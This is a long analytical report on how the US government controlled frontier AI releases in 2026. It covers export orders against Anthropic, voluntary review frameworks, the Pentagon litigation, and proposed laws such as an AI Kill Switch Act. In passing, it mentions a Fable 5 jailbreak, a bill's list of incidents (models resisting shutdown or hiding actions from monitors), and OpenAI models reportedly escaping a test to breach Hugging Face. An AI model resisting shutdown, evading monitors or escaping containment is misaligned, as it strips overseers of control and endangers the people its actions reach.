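On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest frontier models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the story, which relies on two unnamed sources. Until then Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cyber models. One of CNBC's sources said the government would in future have to explicitly approve the partners for such releases. The White House would do this through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse it had launched that week.

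This would go further than the June order. Trump set up the clearinghouse to find and fix vulnerabilities and gave it no authority over who may use a model. A different clause covers the choice of trusted partners, on which developers "collaborate" with the government. That collaboration can become a government veto if a company is unwilling to include anyone officials object to.

A White House official repeated to CNBC the denial made over GPT-5.6, that companies decide on releases themselves. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* accepted the anonymous sources' account, but it relied on CNBC's reporting and had no sources of its own. The two cases in June support that account better. Altman's memo described customer-by-customer approval, and Lutnick's letter of June 26 exempted a list of named organisations that were allowed to use Mythos 5. Officials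 therefore chose early users at least twice, but it is much less certain that they made this a rule for every developer.

### GPT-6 and other later releases

The next releases caused far less public conflict. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The company rated it more dangerous than GPT-5.6, and it was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios'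 *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities.

OpenAI released Astra to trusted organisations first and the public afterwards, the sequence in the executive order. But it presented the staging as its own decision. It had already slowed the release to add safety tests, after finding that the model might reach the Critical level. Its safety overview describes internal and external testing and does not mention a government review. The omission is weak evidence that no review took place, since the overview is a short summary and the framework is confidential.

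So the public wait was planned to be shorter for Astra than for GPT-5.6, even though Astra was more capable of carrying out attacks. One explanation is that the government had already examined Astra privately, as the framework intends, and didn't need to ask for a last-minute delay. Another is that OpenAI had learned what officials wanted and built it into the launch. A third is that officials were less worried because OpenAI had made Astra considerably harder to jailbreak. Outsiders can't tell from the launch whether the August framework is working well, as it would be in the first case, or hardly matters, as in the last.

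It is less clear how Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 went through the review. Anthropic promised early access in June, and that promise may well cover Fable 5.2. Google had its own testing agreement and the precedent of 3.5 Flash Cyber. Both companies had a route to government testing, but this does not show that officials delayed or changed either model.

The government has meanwhile continued to obtain voluntary commitments. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

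### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Under an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity, an official permits it for those who meet a standard, and anyone who goes ahead without permission faces a penalty. No US law forbids developers from releasing untested models, but critics of the review argue that the government has put the other two parts of such a system in place.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes this argument most fully. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It treats the order against Anthropic as the penalty in this system, an "implicit threat" to any developer that declines a request. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, similarly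 told Nolan that the framework is a "de facto licensing regime". Because these critics have such different politics, they are unlikely to be objecting only to this president.

The evidence for this claim is good on early access and timing but weak on standards. Altman's memo and Lutnick's list show officials approving users for early access, and OpenAI waited until the administration was satisfied. But nobody outside the process has identified a level of safety that a model must reach, and the June order doesn't set one. Officials seem to have negotiated each case separately, which gives a developer less to rely on than a licence would, because a licence applicant can at least read the conditions.

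The exemption for open-weight models also suggests that the review is not a licensing system, because a developer can avoid it by publishing a model's weights. Few leading companies will do this, since they make their money by selling hosted access, but a government that wanted to control every powerful model would not have included the exemption.

The think tank worries most about favouritism. It argues that because the list of trusted partners is secret, officials could give one party's national committee an advanced model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. It cites no case in which either has happened. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, but argues that under secret rules nobody could tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one.

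"Licensing in effect" fairly describes what happened with GPT-5.6. A company with a finished product waited until officials were satisfied before selling it widely, while another company's models were off the market by government order. The case for using the term is weaker for the months since August, because no one has shown that the government delayed a release under the new framework.

### What a refusal would cost

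A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule. Levi and colleagues expect the consequences to be commercial, since the company may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner. These consequences vary a good deal between companies. For example, the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Semafor reported, so Anthropic had less defence business left to lose than its rivals.

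hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that the test is classified, so a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The newsletter also considers the opposite outcome, in which the framework becomes irrelevant because no one has to use it. It cites a Council on Foreign Relations assessment that leading American developers will probably take part anyway, "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

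The risk of an export order is the strongest reason for a developer to delay a release when the government asks. While OpenAI waited, it could still supply the new model to a few customers and sell all its older products. Anthropic lost Fable 5 altogether after customers had begun to rely on it, and did not know at first how long the outage would last. A developer that compares the two cases will find waiting much less harmful, even if it thinks an order against it is unlikely. Insurance Journal (2026) noted that the controls on Anthropic arrived just as the largest AI start-ups were preparing to sell shares to the public, when a sudden ban on a main product would do the most damage. Officials do not have to threaten anyone for this risk to influence developers, so the White House can truthfully call its requests voluntary while companies treat them as something more.

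Waiting also helps a developer's competitors. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to Fable and GPT-5.6 and beat them on at least one independent benchmark. A two-week delay matters more when rivals are that close, and if reviews grew longer, a developer might decide that refusing was worth the risk.

In December 2026, two developers appeared to resist a request. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI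 on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

This is limited evidence against the view that developers will do whatever officials ask. The companies did not publicly reject the request, and restricting access to the findings partly gave the NSA what it wanted. They may have agreed to more in private. They were also in a stronger position than Anthropic had been in June. The request concerned research rather than a product, so the government could not apply pressure by cutting off customers for that work, and having two companies involved made it harder to single one out. When they published their statement, it was too early to know whether the government would punish them for it.

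## The view that the executive should be able to stop a release on its own authority

Some officials believe the executive branch should be able to stop a dangerous release without waiting for Congress or a court. Commerce Secretary Lutnick acted on this view in an order in June. David Sacks, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war and Pentagon chief technology officer, have since publicly defended the order. None of them has set out the whole case in one place, but together their statements form a five-step argument.

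### The argument from speed and secret information

The argument starts from how quickly a release can do harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and by Thursday Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anyone else who found it could have used it until somebody changed the model. Officials feared that the models' cyber abilities would become available "to people who shouldn't have them", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Changing the model doesn't help a hospital whose network attackers have already entered, so an official who waits for proof of damage acts too late.

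Supporters of this view also argue that officials have intelligence the developer lacks. This was barely true of the jailbreak in June, because Amazon had told Anthropic about its finding directly. The claim was more plausible for customers. Officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and a software company has few ways of learning whether a foreign buyer answers to another state's intelligence service. According to Reuters, Lutnick's letter cited one such danger, diversion to foreign military intelligence.

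The developer also profits from releasing. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public when the order arrived, which was a bad time to withdraw its best product. It had to judge how serious a fault in that product was, and decided it was minor. If it was wrong, the victims of any attack would have borne most of the loss. Anthropic's record weakens this argument somewhat, since it had earlier kept a Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Still, a company can be sincere about safety and misjudge its own product. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration was surprised when Anthropic did not cooperate with "a reasonable safety request".

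Legislation takes years. On June 12 no federal statute set a safety standard for AI models, and the testing framework in the president's ten-day-old executive order was not due until August, but export law was already in force. Sacks also doesn't want a new agency. In August he mocked Amodei's proposals for regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Someone with that view may see an occasional emergency order as a lighter burden than a permanent regulator.

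Finally, officials can lift an order once the developer has fixed the fault. Sacks wrote that the issue, "while serious, should be easily resolved", and a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added new guardrails. A mistaken order therefore interrupts use and sales for some weeks, whereas attackers may gain something from a mistaken release that nobody can take back.

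Suppose that leaving a dangerous model online would do a hundred times as much damage as withdrawing a model for three weeks, and that an order would prevent that damage. Officials should then issue the order whenever they put the chance of danger above one in a hundred. But almost any frontier model might meet that threshold, because no developer can rule out jailbreaks. The threshold would also be higher if withdrawal did harm beyond lost sales. People who defend networks, for example, lose a useful tool when a model like Fable 5 goes offline.

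### Kessler's defence of the letter

Asked about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but according to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval.

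Oddly, a request to supply one foreign customer goes to several departments, but Commerce alone can send the letter that makes such requests necessary for every foreign customer. Kessler's defenders can reply that the letters exist for cases too urgent for a committee, and that senior officials from several offices discussed Anthropic on the morning of June 12. But the procedure did not require Lutnick to hold that meeting or follow the officials' advice.

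Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

Representative Ami Bera, another Democrat, doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that avoids the route in the June executive order, and that developers now know it. The order calls that route voluntary, but Kessler was telling developers that the bureau might restrict their models if they declined to take it. His answer supports the critics who describe the review as licensing in effect.

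### Export controls as a way to keep companies in line

Michael made the threat more openly in October, the day after the first full meeting of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. As one of its vice chairs, he is responsible for the government's relationship with AI developers. Interviewers from The Information, a technology news outlet, asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

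He cited past limits on the export of encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and said the executive had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also cited the June order as proof that the government would act. He said Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. The company disputes the account of what it refused. He said that if there were ever "a real issue", people could count on the president to "act with urgency".

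The encryption precedent only partly supports Michael. It shows that the government has long used export law to restrict software for security reasons. But those limits applied to a kind of product regardless of who made it, while Michael was talking about companies that do not cooperate.

His position therefore needs a different defence, because the five-step argument justifies only stopping one model while one fault lasts. Michael could argue that officials depend on developers to report faults early, so a developer that hides them is a danger in itself. That would justify penalties for concealing a fault or refusing a test, but not restricting a company's exports because of an unrelated dispute. The phrase "in line" is vague enough to cover both.

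### Whether anyone can check an unexplained order

An official who acts fast on partial information will sometimes be wrong. If the official gives no reasons, the developer cannot point out the mistake, and Congress cannot tell whether the order was justified. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, wrote of the controls on Anthropic that "the logic is opaque." A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government had not indicated before June 12 that it saw the export of Fable as a national security threat.

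Members of both parties raised versions of this complaint with Kessler. Jayapal said the episode raised concerns about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

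He answered the concern about error by saying that the government makes "its own independent assessments". CAISI's testers are qualified to catch a technical mistake, but accounts of June 11 and 12 mention a review by the NSA and none by CAISI. CAISI also belongs to the department that issued the order.

A better reply is that publishing the reasons can be dangerous, because they might expose an intelligence source or teach attackers the jailbreak. This is a good argument for keeping them from the public, but a weak one for keeping them from the developer, who has to repair the fault, or a judge, who can read secret evidence in private. A national security law already requires the government to take some of these steps, and the Pentagon used that law against Anthropic three months before the June order.

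### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

That earlier case is also the main evidence for a second objection, that officials can use an emergency power against a company they dislike. The Pentagon had been a willing customer of Anthropic and included it in a $200 million AI contract in July 2025. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

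Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department in January 2026 that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept that term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This account comes from the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

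Michael wrote the memorandum that supplied most of the reasons. He cited Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt the software would keep working when the military needed it. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

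Hegseth could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the Yale Journal on Regulation points out. He instead chose the rarely used Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which also let him stop contractors from using Anthropic in their work for the department. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic told the court that contract cancellations might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months.

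Officials must do more to exclude a supplier under the 2018 act than to send an "is informed" letter. The head of the agency must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which it may delay only for an urgent security interest. The supplier can then challenge the exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

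### How the D.C. Circuit divided

Anthropic did so on March 9. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

Much of the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The act covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to spy through it or to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company manipulates its model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing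 what government users asked. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic argued that it could not turn Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the Pentagon needs new versions of the model, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. He accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The majority thought the late notice did no harm, because the department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth reconsidered and refused on June 3.

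On free speech, the majority agreed that the constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety and that the exclusion hurt the company, but it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 while the Pentagon kept giving it work, and Hegseth acted only when the contract talks failed. Hegseth had publicly denounced the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", but Katsas gave such language little weight in the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

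Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that it means subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and in a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She did not address the question of free speech because she thought the act gave Hegseth no power to make the designation.

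Henderson's worry about the next supplier is hard to dismiss, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, almost any of them could fit the definition, and the main remaining protection would be the secretary's own judgement of what is necessary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But the Pentagon has a real interest in knowing that software will work during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, stresses the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. He concedes that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review.

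### Whether officials were punishing Anthropic

A second court reached the opposite conclusion about motive in the same dispute. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside a parallel designation that rested on a different, narrower statute. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and noted that the government had banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

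The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, but the two rulings are hard to reconcile on the facts. The breadth of the ban supports Lin, since a department worried only about the reliability of its own systems had no need to interfere with a contractor's civilian work. However, the Pentagon had tolerated the same advocacy for years, which supports Katsas.

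Neither ruling decides whether dislike of Anthropic influenced the export order. Sacks had denied it, but Reece thought the mistrust between the two sides must have affected such decisions. A senior official told FOX Business that the company's "recklessness" about the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, which makes Anthropic's attitude part of the reason for the order. The government's best evidence is that officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model that month, which suggests they were genuinely worried about cyber abilities, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

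The D.C. Circuit's ruling also gives limited support to the wider view. It concerns what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy, while an order against a release restricts what a company may sell to everyone else. The judges did test the government's reasons, but took more than six months to do it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a court working at that pace would have ruled long after the models were back on sale.

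On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the exclusion case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

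## The view that a release may be blocked only under a published law

Many critics of the June order agree with Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. They object that he acted through a private letter, under a law written for other purposes. They want Congress to grant the power in a statute that sets known tests, makes officials state their reasons and lets the developer appeal.

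Anthropic held this view before the order. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to outside testing, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

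The argument holds even if the order was legal. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who once advised the Justice Department on national security, thought the order's legal basis was at least plausible. He still concluded that Congress will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process if Washington means to switch frontier models on and off.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed and too complex, but that companies could at least plan around them. Out of Control's newsletter post *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* predicts that unexplained orders will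 make every company slower to release models, since all software has vulnerabilities that need patching.

These critics want different things from Congress. The Civitas Institute calls for a law that makes vetting mandatory. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants Congress to pass a framework, but mainly to restrain officials who now face few limits. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the order imposed the preclearance that the president's executive order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework. Some of the people who now complain about procedure might therefore not support a bill that created a strong power to block releases, even if its procedures were good.

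### Twelve questions from the House

On June 18, four House members put the complaint to Lutnick in a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, signed it. Duncan notes that Liccardo represents much of Silicon Valley and that Obernolte is a video game developer. The members asked what standard the department had used and how another developer could tell whether its own model might be next, but they did not ask for a new law.

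They asked for a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick first eased the order. Commerce does not appear to have published one, but some answers have come out, mostly through leaked letters and Kessler's July testimony.

| Question | What has come out |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal authority for the order | Mostly answered: the leaked letter cites two provisions |
| 2. Whether Commerce followed the required interagency and public notice process | Partly: Kessler said there was no interagency review and that the law required none |
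| 3. Facts behind the military-intelligence risk | Unanswered |
| 4. Technical evaluations, and who made them | Partly: Kessler pointed to CAISI, press accounts to the NSA |
| 5. Whether other models have the same ability, and whether Commerce tested them all alike | Unanswered by the government |
| 6–7. When officials first raised concerns, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the fault | Conflicting press accounts only |
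| 8–10. Criteria and timelines for withdrawing the order, restoring access or granting a licence | No general criteria; the later letters mention progress and safeguards |
| 11. Who decides whether access returns | Partly: Lutnick signed the letters, after several agencies had approved the changes |
| 12. Whether other developers will get such letters, or a general rule will follow | Partly: Kessler said BIS could restrict companies that avoid the review |

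Kessler's answer to the second question covers only one of the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. He was explaining the procedure for "is informed" letters, as S&P Global reported, and those rest on a different ground from the one the members raised. The members cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that, on their reading, requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Lutnick had relied on the same section of the act. Kessler did not explain how the department could use the emerging-technology power without that process.

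The worst gaps are in questions 5 and 8 to 10, which matter most to other developers because they concern the standard a model must meet. In August, senators asked again in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), which requested, within 30 days, an unclassified account of the process and standards for restricting a model, with a classified annex if necessary. They probably would not have needed to ask if the House members had received a usable answer.

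### The designs on offer

Two of the four signers later introduced bills. Lieu's is more relevant here because it would let the government order models shut down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After an incident, the secretary of homeland security, acting through the head of CISA, could order any of these measures in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

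In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) presents the bill as a recall power like those the government already has over contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. He calls the June order a "blunt trade instrument" and says officials had to improvise because they had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

Lieu introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will have more influence by then, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino, supported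 treating AI's cyber abilities as a national security matter but warned against a response that put American companies and network defenders at a disadvantage, CyberScoop reported.

Obernolte's bill on oversight of frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has a Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own substantive obligations on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules. An outline Trahan published on November 19 moves towards Lieu's position by letting stricter state laws stand, but the sponsors had not published matching bill text by the end of the month.

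In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an essay in a national security magazine, Rasser (2026) calls on Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers written for the purpose. The agency would choose remedies in proportion to the problem and apply the same process to every developer. Allied governments might eventually recognise each other's reviews. Rasser argues that even if the government was right about the fault, it had no trusted way to check one technology company's claims against another's. He does not claim that the June order was retaliation.

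Lieu's bill illustrates what graded steps could look like. Officials writing rules under it would consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model's answers, limit its users or computing power, disable a single capability, or move customers who depend on it to an earlier version. Suspension and shutdown are the most severe steps.

Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step, in which BIS would identify the technical features of a model that concern it and publish them as an entry under 0Y521, a holding category on the export control list. This would need no new law. BIS uses the category for items it wants to control before settling on a permanent listing, and an entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it. Every developer could then see which thresholds concern the government. BIS has not published such an entry for AI models, and its November rule on remote access covers advanced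 chips instead.

Anthropic's own design is the most detailed on the question of when officials may act. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for the four risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator. An agency could act only on certain violations:

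- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards running.

The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers these rules as options for legislators to combine, and says legislators might begin with lighter rules.

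### A fault found on the third day

Suppose that three days after a developer releases a model, researchers at another company find a way to prompt it into producing working attack code. Nobody has used the method against a real target, and the developer thinks the fault is minor.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would decide, but probably could not act yet, because the bill allows an emergency order only after a "covered incident." Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it does from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A user getting past the safeguards is not on the list. The department's lawyers might argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which falls under the bill's definition of lost control. But the bill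 excludes anything that happens in structured testing, and the researchers were testing.

So the bill would probably not have covered the Fable 5 fault, although Lieu cites that episode as proof that Congress should pass it. His other example, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, has a similar problem. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to others. The department could reply that the test stopped being structured when the models escaped. Congress could fix both problems by rewriting the definition to include a credible risk of an incident, a phrase the bill already uses in its instructions for the technical rules.

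If an attacker used the fault and caused enough damage, the department could issue an order that Thursday, and the developer would have until Saturday to ask for reconsideration. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The model would stay restricted throughout. The developer could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court, which spent more than six months on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A company that defied the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day, or $360 million over a period as long as the June shutdown.

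The department would have to send Congress a report on the determination behind its order. The bill does not expressly require the department to give the developer its reasons, which is an odd omission because the bill is meant to improve on a letter that gave no reasons.

Officials would have even less freedom under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework. The agency could not act on its own view of the danger or on the researchers' report, because the researchers are neither the developer nor its evaluator. The evaluator would first have to reassess the model and find a significant risk of catastrophe, and the agency would then have to sue. If the danger was imminent, the agency might get a fast-tracked case or impose a temporary restriction that lapsed unless a court upheld it within a set period. The developer could seek expedited judicial review of any remedy. This process protects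 well against a mistaken shutdown, but the evaluator could delay action in the kind of emergency that worries supporters of executive power.

Rasser's agency would test the researchers' claim and then decide for itself. It might make the developer disable the model's ability to write attack code for a week while leaving everything else running. The emergency powers Congress wrote would determine how quickly the agency could do that and to whom the developer could appeal. The agency would also need skilled testers available at short notice, which is presumably why Rasser asks for adequate resources as well as legal authority.

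Under a 0Y521 entry, a developer whose model exceeded the published thresholds would have known before Monday that it needed licences for foreign users. The discovery on Thursday would change nothing unless BIS had included resistance to jailbreaks among the thresholds. If it had not, the bureau would have to revise the entry or send another private letter to act on the discovery. A company refused a licence can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agencies. An entry would therefore provide known tests but very little of the appeal that this view calls for. It would also restrict only foreign users, however dangerous the model was when Americans used it.

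### Whether a statute would be too slow

A statute could let officials act as fast as they did in June. Lieu's bill requires no hearing before an emergency order, and Anthropic's framework allows temporary restrictions before a court has ruled. Under both, officials would have to justify their actions afterwards.

Getting the statute passed is a bigger problem. Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. A free-speech challenge to licensing could delay a new law further. The Civitas Institute counts dozens of hearings since 2022, perhaps hundreds, and notes that Congress has chosen not to legislate on AI releases. It argues that this inaction does not invite the president to act alone. But if a seriously dangerous model came out next month, someone who insists on a published law would have to accept either an improvised order or none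 at all. Until a law passes, the most defensible position is probably that of the senators, who asked the administration in their letter to explain its current standards but did not ask it to give up acting quickly.

### Whether fixed thresholds would go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a threshold based on computing power will miss more of them each year. Anthropic acknowledges this and proposes that an agency review the criteria at least annually, and that legislators might later add a threshold based on what a model can do. Lieu's bill would require the department to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and annually after that. Skladany argues more generally in *Adaptive AI Laws* that law itself has to innovate to respond to uncertain advances in AI.

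These updates bring back some of the discretion the statute was supposed to limit. An agency that can redefine which models are covered could in principle write a definition that fits only one company. The risk is smaller than with a private letter, because a rule is public and other developers can object to it. Anthropic would also require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standard.

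The problem with revenue thresholds is that they can apply to new companies too late. Under Lieu's bill as written, a new company could release a model as capable as Fable 5 and remain exempt until the year after its sales from that model reached $500 million. Anthropic's alternative test, research spending, would cover some of these companies earlier.

### Whether large developers would write the rules for themselves

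Opponents suspect that large developers want regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's essay would bring new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises the same worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. It still says a predictable process would be better than an improvised one if the government does intervene.

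Rasser replies that the current system is already captured. In June, one company's private and unvalidated claim led the government to take another company's product off the market. This is a good criticism of the June process, but it does not show that a permanent agency would resist lobbying better. Developers would have years to build relationships with its staff, while officials handling a one-day emergency hear from whoever happens to call. Anthropic's framework includes some protections for the outside evaluators, such as assigning them to developers at random, funding them from a common pool and making their staff wait before taking a job with a developer. By its own account, though, a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

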